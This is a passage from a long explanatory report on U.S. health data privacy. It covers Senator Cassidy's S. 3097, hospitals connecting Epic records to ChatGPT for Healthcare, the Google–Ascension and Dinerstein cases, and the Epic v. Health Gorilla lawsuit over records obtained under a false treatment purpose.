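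Most of the other changes made the bill stronger, but the committee dropped the duty to notify users. Under the original text, a company using a patient's right of access to obtain records would first have had to tell the patient, in plain language, that HIPAA would no longer protect the records and who else might receive them. Companies whose devices or apps generate wellness data, such as step counts, would have had a similar duty and would also have had to offer an opt-out. Both duties would have taken effect a year after enactment, without HHS having to write any rules.

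At the March hearing, Cassidy had said he wanted a pop-up like this to warn people how a company might use what they upload. His amendment then removed the provision. Budhraja notes that the public record does not show who asked for the change. The change is easy to miss because the summary on the Senate HELP Committee's website, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, still describes the earlier text.

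The warning would not have restricted what companies did with the data, but it would have reached patients as they were deciding and cost little. HHS's rules must still give people a right to a privacy notice, so the department could bring the warning back, though companies would probably oppose putting it on the sign-up screen.

### What the research exclusions mean for trial recruitment

The committee also excluded information subject to federal rules on human research or to Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for running trials. Research overseen by an institutional review board (IRB) is exempt from the limits on collecting and keeping data.

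How the bill would treat a company that recruits trial participants depends largely on how the company got the records. A company that screens charts for a hospital is usually a business associate, so it would stay under HIPAA and its research rules. A company that invites cancer patients to upload their records and matches them to trials would be a regulated entity under the bill. It would seem to need a patient's written authorization before sending her name to a drug company, because that is a transfer.

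The exclusions complicate this, since most recruitment happens before anyone has joined a study. If an IRB has approved the matching database as research, the company could probably keep the records of people who matched nothing and check them against new trials for years. A competitor without that approval would have to justify keeping them. This would give recruiters a reason to seek IRB approval, which would at least subject them to a committee's oversight. But an IRB can waive consent, and patients who uploaded their records to find a trial might not realize that the records were in a research database.

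### Government demands for health data

HIPAA allows more disclosure to the police than many patients would expect. A hospital may give them records in response to a warrant, a court order or a grand jury subpoena, and in response to some administrative requests, which do not need a judge's approval. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces the regulation's text.

S. 3097 would bar regulated entities from selling or transferring health information to any level of government without a warrant, subpoena, court order or "other compulsory process". That last phrase probably includes subpoenas that an agency issues itself. The ban would therefore mainly stop voluntary deals, such as a data broker selling location records to a sheriff, and would be less effective against an agency determined to get one person's chats.

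The reported bill also says that HHS's rules may not allow companies to disclose data in order to investigate or punish people for seeking or providing health care, or for helping someone get it. HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (2024) set a similar limit for hospitals and insurers, barring disclosures aimed at people merely for seeking or providing lawful reproductive care. A federal judge in Texas struck it down nationwide in June 2025. If S. 3097 passed, the data in a patient's period-tracking app could have a protection that her hospital records no longer have.

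The bill also would not affect what agencies demand from hospitals. The Consumer Product Safety Commission plans to start expanding its injury-tracking system in 2027. McDermott+ (2026), a health policy consultancy, cites reports that hospitals may have to submit EHR data through a federally designated exchange network. Some people in the industry worry about what the government would do with the data and whether hospitals could be penalized for refusing to submit it.

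### The case against relying on it

The bill gives individuals no right to sue. HHS and the FTC would divide enforcement and use HIPAA's civil penalties. As under HIPAA now, patients could only complain to an agency and hope it acted. Washington State residents would keep their right to sue under state law, because the bill, like HIPAA, leaves stricter state laws in place.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill on July 13 that takes nearly the opposite approach to S. 3097. The U.S. Senate's *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) would ban companies from buying or selling Americans' health and location data. eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026) reports that the ban includes data collected through AI services, that individuals could sue, and that the FTC would get more than $1 billion over ten years for enforcement.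 The bill is simpler and easier to enforce than S. 3097. But because it targets sales, it would do little about training on health data or changes to a company's terms, and OpenAI says it does not sell users' data. Its Senate cosponsors are two Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent, so it has poor prospects in a Republican Senate.

Another problem with S. 3097 is delay. Digital Health Insights estimates that its substantive obligations would take effect in 2028 at the earliest. The wait could be longer, since HHS finished its latest changes to HIPAA in November 2026, almost six years after proposing them. Hellman reports that under those changes, from July 2027, hospitals will not be allowed to impose unreasonable identity checks on people who request their records, and a request through an app will count as a written one. More records will then leave HIPAA's protection well before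 any new federal rule could apply to the companies receiving them.

HHS's rules might also fail in court. The judge who struck down the reproductive health rule found that HHS had gone beyond the authority HIPAA gave it, and an appeal ended in September 2025. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Liu thinks HHS would have a stronger legal position under S. 3097, because Congress would be telling it directly to write the rules. But terms like "reasonable expectations" would still invite lawsuits, and he expects HHS to copy HIPAA closely out of caution, which could give step counts the same protection as fertility logs.

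These are good reasons not to expect much soon, but weaker reasons to oppose the bill. Congress could add a right to sue, and a rule that is slow to arrive but survives in court would be better than a privacy notice that a company can quickly rewrite. At least the ban on giving data to government seems to apply directly, without waiting for HHS.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

S. 3097 does not appear to have moved since August 4, when Cassidy reported it to the full Senate and it went on the calendar. That is the last action listed on IFEBP's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, a page from an employee benefits association that tracks the bill with congressional data. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, became a cosponsor on August 5. At the end of August, no vote was scheduled and the House had no matching bill.

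Around the start of October, the Senate passed a different health bill from Cassidy and Hassan, on cybersecurity, by unanimous consent (Greig, 2026, *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill*). S. 3097 could pass the Senate quickly in the same way, but a single senator could block that. The House would also have to pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, or its supporters will have to introduce it again.

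## ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic: hospitals connecting their record systems to an AI company

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI began letting hospitals connect their Epic records to ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version of its chatbot it sells to health care organizations. A doctor can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit and get an answer drawn from the chart. HIPAA applies to this version, but not to the consumer one, because OpenAI signs a contract that makes it the hospital's business associate. The patient is not a party to that contract and will often not know it exists.

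### From the chart to the doctor's screen

Before any doctor can use the connection, the hospital's Epic staff must request OpenAI's app and switch it on, according to OpenAI's help page *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*. An administrator then gives ChatGPT the address of the hospital's FHIR server and chooses which staff roles may use the connection. OpenAI tells hospitals to try it on made-up records first.

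Suppose the patient with the A1c of 8.1 percent comes back for a follow-up. Her doctor signs in to Epic through ChatGPT with his own account, types her record number and asks what is new. Epic releases only what he could already open, which may include notes, medications, diagnoses, past visits and lab results. ChatGPT writes a summary that mentions the 8.1 and points to the entry in the chart. It cannot order a repeat test, message her or change the record. In some hospitals the doctor can request and read the summary without leaving Epic.

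ChatGPT fetches one patient's information when a doctor asks for it, so OpenAI doesn't need to keep a copy of the hospital's whole database. But any weakness in the hospital's access rules carries over to the connection. If a clerk can open a neighbor's chart in Epic, and the administrator has given clerks the plugin, the clerk can now have ChatGPT summarize the chart in seconds. ChatGPT for Healthcare keeps audit logs that could help expose this if someone reads them. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which is part of the contract, makes the hospital responsible for monitoring its staff.

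The doctor's conversation with ChatGPT creates a new copy of part of the patient's record. OpenAI keeps it for as long as the hospital's contract lasts, unless a user deletes it or the hospital chooses a shorter period. OpenAI bars hospitals from using ChatGPT to maintain the official records that patients have a right to see. The patient would therefore probably not receive the conversation if she asked for her chart, even if her doctor had relied on it.

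OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists some ChatGPT functions that the contract does not cover, including "improved memory", which draws on a user's past chats, and scheduled tasks that start when something happens in a connected app. OpenAI switches both off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, but an administrator can turn them on for some staff, who must then avoid using them with patient information. The dots that can work from a consumer's health data are covered, so a hospital could let staff use those agents with patient records.

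### What the contract has to settle

HIPAA lets a hospital give records to a contractor only to help with the hospital's own functions. The contractor may not use them for its own purposes, apart from its management and administration. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) sets out ten things the contract must cover, with model clauses. The contractor is also directly liable to HHS if it uses records in ways the contract does not allow.

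Hospitals seldom publish the contracts they sign. OpenAI has published a template dated November 2024, but it predates ChatGPT for Healthcare, and a large hospital may have negotiated different terms. A small organization may not negotiate at all, since OpenAI lets eligible API customers accept a standard agreement in their account settings.

| Subject | What HIPAA requires | OpenAI's published terms |
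|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The contract must state them | Providing the service, OpenAI's own management and legal duties, and anything else the law permits |
| Training models | No clause specifically on training | Not mentioned in the template, but OpenAI's product pages rule it out |
| Retention | No fixed period | The length of the contract, unless the hospital or a user deletes sooner |
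| Subcontractors | They must accept the same restrictions | The same |
| Breach notice | The contractor must report breaches and any use the contract does not allow | "Promptly", with no number of days |
| Return or destruction | Required when the contract ends, if feasible | OpenAI certifies it if the hospital asks in writing |

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Healthcare* promises that the company does not train its models on content shared with the service. OpenAI's general terms for business customers have also ruled out such training by default. HHS advises the parties to specify whether the contractor may de-identify records and how it may use the resulting data, but the template does neither. Its permission for uses "otherwise permitted by applicable law" is vague enough to cause disputes. A careful hospital would settle both points in the signed contract, especially since OpenAI rewrote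 its consumer promise on training in November.

In another clause, the parties agree that whatever the hospital sends is the minimum necessary, which leaves the hospital to decide how much of a chart the task requires. But with a live connection, the doctor's question and ChatGPT's requests determine what leaves Epic, and no one at the hospital reviews each transfer. The hospital can limit which types of data the app may read, but it would have to set those limits in advance for every patient.

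The template also caps OpenAI's total liability under the agreement at $1 million or three times what the hospital paid in the past year, whichever is greater. If a breach exposed a million patients, $1 million would amount to $1 per patient. A hospital paying $10 million a year could recover up to $30 million. The cap does not limit what HHS could fine OpenAI.

When it introduced the product in January, OpenAI (2026) said that patient data remain under the organization's control. This fairly describes the settings, because a hospital can shorten data retention, hold its own encryption keys and cut off a user. The contract favors the hospital less than the word "control" might imply. For instance, OpenAI can revise the configuration guide, even though the guide is part of the agreement.

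### What OpenAI's evaluation measured

OpenAI had physicians rate ChatGPT's answers in 27 clinical uses of connected records, such as reviewing medications and preparing a handoff to another doctor. *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the physicians gave 4,363 ratings and judged 99.1 percent of responses safe, which leaves about 39 ratings that were not "safe". The announcement does not give the physicians' definition of safety or the number of separate responses and patients the ratings covered.

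These are good results for a tool whose output a doctor is supposed to check, but they provide almost no evidence about privacy. An answer about a sore knee could be accurate and medically safe and still mention the patient's psychiatric history to an orthopedist who didn't need it, and the physicians would have no reason to mark it down. Rating the answer also can't show whether the person asking had a legitimate reason to open the chart, or how much of it ChatGPT read to produce a short answer. Hospitals could test these things. For example, UCSF Health, which is piloting the integration, could compare the data each question pulled from Epic with the data the answer used.

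### Why hospitals don't ask patients

A doctor who has ChatGPT summarize a chart before a visit is using it for treatment, so the hospital doesn't need the patient's permission. HHS restated in August 2025 that asking for consent is optional, according to Privacy Daily's *HHS Updates Publishes New Guidance on HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2025).

The United States nearly required most providers to get a patient's consent before using records, even for treatment. HHS included this requirement in the version of the Privacy Rule it issued in December 2000. Pharmacists quickly saw a problem, because doctors often phone in prescriptions before the patient has signed anything at the pharmacy. In 2002, the trade magazine Drug Topics welcomed a proposal to drop the requirement. HHS removed it that August, after receiving more than 11,000 public comments on its proposed changes. In its press release, HHS (2002)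 quoted Secretary Tommy Thompson as saying that the old rule would have made sick people "run all around town getting signatures".

The abandoned consent would have given patients little power. According to HHS's explanation, reproduced by Bricker Graydon, it was a one-time, general permission that a patient could revoke, but a provider could refuse to treat anyone who did not give it. Bringing it back would give patients another page to sign at the front desk but no information about OpenAI.

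A hospital can refuse a patient's request to restrict the use of her records, but it must honor any restriction it accepts, according to HHS's *Uses and Disclosures for Treatment, Payment, and Health Care Operations*. OpenAI's template gives hospitals another reason to refuse. HHS's model contract has an optional clause requiring the hospital to tell its contractor about restrictions it has accepted, while OpenAI's template requires the hospital to guarantee that it has accepted none that may affect OpenAI's use of the data. A hospital might comply by keeping the patient's chart out of ChatGPT entirely, but refusing her request is easier.

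### Google and Ascension

In November 2019, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ascension, a Catholic health system with about 2,600 hospitals, clinics and other sites, was sending Google the records of millions of patients. The data for the project, known inside Google as Nightingale, included names, birth dates, diagnoses, lab results and hospital stays. Neither patients nor most doctors knew about the project. According to the *Journal*, at least 150 Google employees had access to much of the data.

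Google and Ascension responded that the work complied with HIPAA. They had signed a business associate agreement, and Google could use the records only to provide services to Ascension and could not combine them with its consumer data. Google was moving Ascension's systems to its cloud and building a tool that let doctors search a patient's records from different systems in one place. OpenAI is selling hospitals a quite similar tool seven years later.

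HHS's Office for Civil Rights opened an inquiry but does not appear to have announced any violation or penalty. Senators Richard Blumenthal, Bill Cassidy and Elizabeth Warren wrote to the companies for details, and Cassidy and Warren now have competing bills on health data. An anonymous employee on the project wrote in *The Guardian* that patients should be able to opt in or out. In 2017, the British privacy regulator had criticized a London hospital for not properly telling patients that it shared their records with DeepMind, another Google company.

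People were angry that a company which already knew their searches and locations had received their charts too, and that they had learned of it from a newspaper. Some dismiss this reaction as ignorance of HIPAA, since sending records to contractors was already routine. HIPAA doesn't distinguish between Google and a billing firm, but patients reasonably do, because a billing firm has less other information to connect to the record and less to gain from it.

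The Epic integration improves on Nightingale in one important way. It releases information when a clinician asks, whereas Google's staff worked with identified records in bulk. But patients depend on OpenAI's contract as they did on Google's, and they could not read either one.

### Dinerstein v. Google

Matt Dinerstein's court challenge to a hospital's deal with an AI developer shows how little the law offers patients. He stayed twice at the University of Chicago Medical Center in 2015. The university later gave Google several years of adult patients' records so that researchers could train models to predict events such as deaths and readmissions. It removed names and other direct identifiers but left in the dates of care, and it included doctors' notes stripped of identifying details. HIPAA allows hospitals to share records with dates for research as a "limited data set" if the recipient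 signs an agreement not to identify anyone, as Google had.

Dinerstein sued both institutions in 2019. He argued that Google could identify patients from the dates in their records because it also collected location data from phones. If a phone was at the hospital on the days when a record showed an admission and a discharge, Google could work out whose record it was. He also argued that the university had sold his information, because in return it received a perpetual license to use the models Google trained.

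HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so he sued under Illinois law, claiming among other things that the university had broken promises in its admission form and privacy notice. Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer dismissed all his claims in September 2020. She thought the license might count as payment in a sale. But the contract claim required economic damage, and he had not persuaded her that he had overpaid for his care or lost money he could have earned from his own data.

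In July 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding that Dinerstein had no standing to sue. Federal courts hear only cases in which the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury or faces an imminent one. Dinerstein did not claim that Google had identified him or tried to, and its contract forbade it to do so. The court found it too speculative that Google might identify him later. It also held that a breach of contract without actual harm was not enough for standing. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so in principle he could have tried a state court, where the federal standing rule does not apply.

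The result makes sense under the law of standing, since he couldn't show that anything had happened to him. But a patient in his position could hardly find out. Only Google could see whether someone had matched its location data with the hospital's records, and a plaintiff usually can't demand a company's internal documents until the case survives a motion to dismiss. Neither court ruled that the data were safe or that sharing them was right. The case is also a poor guide to a real leak from a hospital's AI vendor, because patients whose records had reached strangers would have a much better claim to injury.

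### What patients know about AI in their care

Many patients do not know whether their doctors use AI. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter article, reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults. Only 16 percent said that a health care provider had ever used AI in their care, 37 percent thought none had, and 46 percent did not know. Yet in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81 percent of physicians reported using AI in their practices.

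The two figures would differ even if every patient were perfectly informed, so the gap between them doesn't measure secret AI use. Pew asked patients about their own care, while the association asked physicians about their practices. The association's list of 17 uses included billing and summarizing research. A doctor who asks an AI system about the latest diabetes guideline counts toward the 81 percent, but she may never have given it a patient's information. The 81 percent also combines 72 percent who named at least one use with 9 percent who weren't sure which uses their practices had.

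The 46 percent who said they didn't know are more informative because their answer doesn't depend on what counts as AI. Federal figures that Ashoo cites also suggest that some patients who said "never" were wrong. In 2024, 71 percent of hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their EHRs, such as software that flags patients at risk of sepsis. Patients can't see the alerts this software sends to a nurse's screen.

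Pew also found that 72 percent considered it extremely or very important for providers to tell them about AI use, and 56 percent wanted to know even when it was used to schedule an appointment. A hospital's privacy notice usually will not tell them. HIPAA requires the notice to describe how the hospital may use records, but a notice that lists "treatment" can cover ChatGPT without mentioning AI or OpenAI.

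### Notice and the right to refuse

The two main arguments for leaving patients out are that asking them would slow down care and that the hospital remains accountable whatever software it uses. Thompson's argument about signatures is strong against requiring consent before treatment, since an unconscious patient cannot sign a form and an emergency doctor should not have to check one before reading about an allergy. But it is a weak argument against notifying patients, because a hospital could publish the name of its AI vendor and the terms on training on its website and in its portal without delaying care.

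A right to refuse would be harder to provide, because the hospital would need a way to block one patient's chart from one app, and a doctor could forget the refusal and paste the notes in by hand. The patient might also be worse off if ChatGPT would have noticed a drug interaction that a tired doctor missed. But care would continue, because the doctor could read the chart in Epic, as doctors did before September. Hospitals could let patients refuse except in emergencies, at least while the product is new.

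The argument from accountability is stronger, and it is partly true. A hospital that learns of a serious violation by its contractor must take reasonable steps to stop it and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible. HHS can inspect OpenAI's records on its use of patient data. But HHS learns of many problems from complaints, and patients cannot complain about an arrangement they don't know about. The list of disclosures they can request leaves out those made for treatment and operations. After *Dinerstein*, they cannot expect a federal court to examine the arrangement unless they can show harm.

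Hospitals can fairly reply that they have never told patients about computerized readings of heart tracings or automatic warnings about drug interactions, and that patients would not read a notice about every piece of software. Michelle Mello and colleagues proposed in *JAMA*, as Ashoo summarizes, that the duty to notify should depend on how serious the physical risk is and whether patients have a meaningful chance to act on the information. By that test, a summary that a doctor checks against the chart might not require notice. However, the test considers physical risk, so it does not address a patient who objects to OpenAI holding her records at all. Her chance to act also depends on the hospital, which can make notice pointless by offering no choice.

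State laws differ on whether patients must be told. Texas requires disclosure when a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment", which seems broad enough to include a chart summary. California's rule covers certain AI-generated messages to patients and exempts any that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. It would not require UCSF, where the Epic pilot is running, to tell patients about a summary written for their doctor.

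## Epic v. Health Gorilla: alleged misuse of the networks that pass records between providers

In January 2026, Epic, three hospital systems and the health software company OCHIN sued Health Gorilla, which connects clinics and health businesses to the national networks for exchanging records. They allege that Health Gorilla's customers obtained nearly 300,000 patient records by pretending to treat the patients, and that the records were then offered to lawyers. One customer, GuardDog Telehealth, has admitted requesting records for treatment and passing them to law firms. Health Gorilla denies the allegations, and no court has decided whether it did anything wrong.

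On the exchange networks, a hospital's software sends charts to organizations that the hospital's staff may never have heard of, whereas a hospital that connects Epic to ChatGPT has chosen OpenAI and signed a contract with it.

### How the networks answer a request

The lawsuit concerns two national frameworks, Carequality and TEFCA. Private organizations created Carequality and Congress created TEFCA, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026), a ruling on related lawsuits. Both are sets of contracts and technical rules, and neither stores charts centrally. In Carequality, companies known as implementers connect health organizations to the framework. In TEFCA, Qualified Health Information Networks (QHINs) connect participants, and participants can connect subparticipants. Health Gorilla is both an implementer and a QHIN. Epic is also an implementer,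 so it is suing a competitor.

Carequality is the much larger of the two. It told reporters that more than 600,000 care providers and 4,200 hospitals use it, and that it supports the exchange of 1.2 billion clinical documents a month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues*.

Suppose the patient whose A1c was 8.1 percent faints while visiting her sister in another state. The emergency department enters her name, birth date and address, and its software sends out a query giving "treatment" as the reason. Her own hospital's system finds the match and returns her diagnoses and medications without anyone there reading the request. The health data consultant Brendan Keeler explains in *Epic v. Health Gorilla* that once a requester appears in the framework's directory, other members must answer its treatment queries automatically and in real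 time. The process is automated for cases like hers, when nobody may be available to approve the request.

A company that had never met her could use the same query to get her records. According to the complaint, as reported by HIPAA Journal, a company already admitted to the framework needs only basic details such as a patient's name. "Treatment" is also the most useful false reason to give, because under HIPAA it removes both the need for the patient's permission and the minimum necessary limit, so the company may receive the whole chart.

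A hospital answering a request can't check the stated reason, so the implementers have to screen requesters beforehand. They must ensure that their members request records for a medical purpose, according to the law firm King & Spalding's summary of the case. But an implementer earns its money from the customers it is supposed to screen, and its decisions affect every other member of the framework.

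### What the complaint alleges

Epic noticed in the fall of 2022 that law firms seemed to have patients' records, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Company admits it diverted private patient records to law firms* (2026). The complaint, filed more than three years later, describes a market for "mass torts", lawsuits in which many people claim that the same product harmed them. A lawyer assembling claims against a drug's maker needs people who took the drug and then became ill, and a medical chart shows both.

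Epic and the other plaintiffs allege that companies posed as providers by using shell entities, fictitious websites and sham National Provider Identifiers, the federal numbers that identify doctors and clinics. They also allege that the companies put useless documents into the networks to appear to be treating patients, and that when the networks caught one company, its owners started another. As an example, Keeler cites the complaint's claim that Daniel Baker, a co-founder of the defendant Mammoth Rx, was also a founding member of Integritort, a company involved in an earlier dispute between Epic and the network company Particle Health.

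The plaintiffs accuse Health Gorilla of admitting these customers knowingly or despite clear warning signs. They are suing for fraud, aiding and abetting fraud, and breach of contract, as well as under federal computer crime and California consumer protection laws. The figure of nearly 300,000 covers only records from organizations that use Epic. Epic says the companies also took an unknown number from other organizations, including the Department of Veterans Affairs.

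### RavillaMed and the records it did not send back

RavillaMed offers chronic care management, which usually means regular calls and care plans for people with long-term illnesses. According to the complaint, as reported in TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, RavillaMed obtained more than 17,000 records from Epic users in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, but sent far fewer back. The records it obtained in those two months make up about 9 percent of the records at issue.

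Epic treats the imbalance as a warning sign because providers who treat patients write notes, which normally become available to the patients' other doctors. The August total also raises a question about staffing. Medicare's basic payment for chronic care management requires at least 20 minutes of staff time per patient per month. If the 17,000 records all belonged to different patients and RavillaMed was treating them all, this care would take about 5,700 hours a month, or roughly 35 full-time employees.

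But the imbalance could have innocent explanations. Several records could belong to one patient. A new service might collect thousands of old charts when it enrolls its first patients, before it has written many notes of its own, and a small practice's software might be poor at sharing its notes. The figures also come from the plaintiffs and cover only traffic with Epic users. Even if RavillaMed treated nobody, the imbalance wouldn't show where the records went. A company could also hide an imbalance by sending back junk documents, as the complaint alleges some defendants did, so an honest provider with bad software might look worse than a fraudulent one that did this.

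According to Paubox, an email security company, the complaint alleges that RavillaMed passed records to LlamaLab, an AI company that retrieves medical records for injury claims, and that LlamaLab sold them to attorneys. The complaint adds that RavillaMed's owner, Avinash Ravilla, is married to LlamaLab's director of patient records and automation. Five days before the suit, Health Gorilla supplied a sworn statement in which Ravilla denied any business arrangement with LlamaLab. The marriage makes the denial less convincing but doesn't disprove it. RavillaMed's staffing, bills and contracts would be better evidence, and the plaintiffs could demand those if the case reaches discovery.

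RavillaMed denies the allegations and says Epic is attacking a smaller competitor. It would help to know exactly what these companies do and how they compete with Epic, as Keeler (2026) remarks in a later post on *Epic v. Health Gorilla*.

### Health Gorilla's defense

Health Gorilla describes itself as infrastructure and says that it does not request, access or review patients' health information, and that it relied in good faith on what its customers told it. By its account, Epic raised concerns about four organizations roughly three months before suing, and Health Gorilla promptly suspended their connections and began an investigation with the networks and several large health systems. Health Gorilla (2026) adds that the lawsuit relies on facts the company had volunteered during that process, and that none of the health systems that took part is a plaintiff.

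In February Health Gorilla asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing first that the dispute belongs in Carequality's internal process. Carequality's contract sends disputes there unless a member expects irreparable harm and seeks "immediate injunctive relief", which Health Gorilla says requires an emergency motion that Epic never filed. It also argues that the plaintiffs have no contract rights they can enforce against it, that they have not identified a specific false statement by Health Gorilla, and that their losses are the costs of investigations they chose to carry out. On aiding and abetting, it argues that the law requires actual knowledge of the fraud, and that the plaintiffs allege at most that it should have known.

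In a statement to Wicklund (2026), reported in *Health Gorilla Asks Court to Dismiss Epic Lawsuit*, Epic replied to that last point that Health Gorilla had a responsibility to know why its customers were taking the data. Health Gorilla's argument may win in court, but it is less reassuring to patients. If Health Gorilla was honest and its customers fooled it for years, the screening that hospitals rely on failed anyway.

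Health Gorilla also says the disputed records amount to less than 0.03 percent of the volume on the networks, which is about 300,000 divided by Carequality's 1.2 billion documents a month. The figure supports the claim that most exchange is legitimate, and is a good reason not to shut the networks down. Health Gorilla has received reports that some providers paused or tightened their responses after the lawsuit, which could leave an emergency doctor without a record of a patient's allergies. But the percentage is a poor measure of how well the screening works, because it leaves out any misuse that nobody has noticed.

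More broadly, the company accuses Epic of using its market power to control access to medical data. Texas and Particle Health have made similar complaints. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Files Antitrust Suit Against Epic Systems Over Health Data* (2025) reports that the state sued Epic last December, and Particle has its own antitrust case. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit* reports that the judge in Particle's case let the main monopolization claims proceed, though Epic points out that she also found Carequality's corrective action plan for Particle "entirely reasonable". Epic may well benefit from making its rivals look careless. That would be a reason to examine its evidence closely, but it would not show that the requests were for treatment.

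### What GuardDog admitted, and what it said a week later

On March 13, GuardDog left the case by agreeing to a judgment against it. According to the filing, quoted in Epic's *Defendant GuardDog Telehealth Admits to Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026), GuardDog had planned to offer chronic care management and remote monitoring, but that "did not happen". Instead, throughout its existence it had requested, reviewed and summarized records and provided them to law firms. It got the records through Carequality "by asserting a treatment purpose". It also admitted that its predecessor had done the same since 2022.

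The court entered the judgment on March 20, according to OPEN MINDS's *GuardDog Telehealth Judgment & Permanent Injunction Bar Access To TEFCA, Carequality*. GuardDog may never again request records through TEFCA or Carequality, and it had to delete the ones it had obtained. It paid no damages. The judgment is binding, but its account of the facts comes from an agreement between the parties, as no judge or jury had weighed the evidence.

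GuardDog's statements about Health Gorilla are weaker than its statements about itself. It said that it "understood and believed" that Health Gorilla was aware of GuardDog's work for law firms. According to Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records*, GuardDog believed the requests were allowed because of conversations with Meredith Manak of Unit 387, another defendant, and with Health Gorilla's representatives. Keeler's March post on *Epic v. Health Gorilla* lists Health Gorilla's knowledge among GuardDog's admissions, but GuardDog can only admit what it believed. Keeler also notes that the admissions don't bind the other defendants, although the plaintiffs could use them as evidence.

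Health Gorilla first responded that GuardDog had never told it of any use other than treatment and had refused to cooperate with its investigation, according to MedCity News' *Why The Epic-Health Gorilla Case Just Got Juicier* (2026). Then, on the day the court entered the judgment, the two companies issued a joint press release in which Justine Hanna, GuardDog's co-owner, said that the services were always for treatment, "including when GuardDog sent records to law firms", and that the patients had signed HIPAA authorizations. Health Gorilla released a 2025 marketing case study in which GuardDog described itself as a telehealth provider, and said it had recordings of 21 meetings, from July 2024 to November 2025, in which GuardDog made the same claims.

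Hanna's account is hard to reconcile with a filing in which GuardDog agreed that its planned care never happened. The recordings help Health Gorilla's case on what it knew, but they also show that the vetting relied almost entirely on the customer's own description, since GuardDog could apparently describe treatment in 21 meetings without having to show that it had treated anyone.

The authorizations, if they exist, would make GuardDog's conduct less serious, though still improper. A patient who is suing a drug company usually wants her lawyer to have her records, and her signature allows the hospital to send them. The lawyer would normally submit the signed form to the hospital's records office, where someone can check who signed it, which records it covers and whether it has expired. By giving treatment as the reason, GuardDog got the charts without this check. GuardDog's quoted admissions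 do not extend to the complaint's worst allegation, that companies took the records of people who had no lawyer and offered those people as potential clients.

### SelfRx's 21 patients

Epic alleged that someone used the Carequality directory entry of SelfRx, a company that helps people manage chronic conditions, to take more than 100,000 records. According to Epic's *Abuse on the Interoperability Networks*, SelfRx's founder stated in a sworn declaration that the company had requested records for only 21 patients and that he did not know who took the rest. Olsen (2026) reported in June, in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*, that Epic was dropping its claims against the company.

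The declaration is sworn, but nobody has tested it at trial. If it is true, checking that SelfRx was a real provider would not have prevented the misuse, because another party could make requests in its name. If Epic counts these records in its total, they are about a third of all the records at issue. Requests made in another company's name should be an easier problem to solve than judging what counts as treatment. A network company could ask each customer how many patients it has and investigate when a business with 21 patients requests thousands of records.

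### The patients' lawsuits

Patients have sued separately. On August 7, the panel of federal judges that handles related lawsuits sent nine proposed nationwide class actions to Judge K. Michael Moore in southern Florida, where Health Gorilla has its headquarters. Five were already there, and the others came from California and Michigan. The patients claim negligence and breach of implied contract, and some also claim invasion of privacy. All of them are suing Health Gorilla, and some are also suing Epic or the hospitals that released the records, including Trinity Health and Reid Health, which are co-plaintiffs in Epic's lawsuit. These patients argue that Epic's exchange network was deficiently designed and that the hospitals didn't protect their records from improper requests.

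The panel wrote that "Health Gorilla's conduct led to all the alleged breaches" when explaining why one judge should handle the pretrial work. This was not a finding of fault, because the panel had not heard evidence on who was to blame.

The patients' chances may depend on standing, the issue that ended *Dinerstein v. Google*, but they may have better evidence of injury than Dinerstein did. UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system, has told patients that Health Gorilla requested information "under the pretext of providing treatment", and that the information could have included names, diagnoses and medical history. The identity theft claims look weaker, at least for UPMC's patients, because UPMC said the records did not include Social Security numbers.

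UPMC learned of the requests from Epic. A patient could hardly have discovered them on her own, because a hospital that believed the stated reason for a request would have left it off the list of disclosures that patients can ask to see.

The panel also said it intended to move Epic's own suit to Florida, subject to objections from the parties. If that happens, the same judge will hear Epic argue that Health Gorilla let impostors into the networks and patients argue that Epic should have stopped them. The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, an undated case-tracking page, lists the case in the California court. It includes the GuardDog injunction and the SelfRx dismissal but no ruling on the motions to dismiss, which were due to be heard on April 23.

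### Companies that use AI to summarize records

LlamaLab denies ever selling, stealing or misusing patient data. It says it helps injured people retrieve the records they need for their cases and has no connection to the other defendants. The claims against it are still pending, so GuardDog's admission is a better guide for AI companies. GuardDog gave treatment as its reason for requesting charts that it then summarized for law firms, which was a problem whether nurses or software wrote the summaries.

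The same summary of a diabetic patient's chart could therefore be proper or improper, depending on who wants it and why. An AI company that writes it for the doctor treating her relies on the doctor's right to see the record. If its customer is only posing as a clinic, the company has no more right to the chart than the customer does. An app that fetches records for the patient herself should request them through individual access services, which exist for that purpose.

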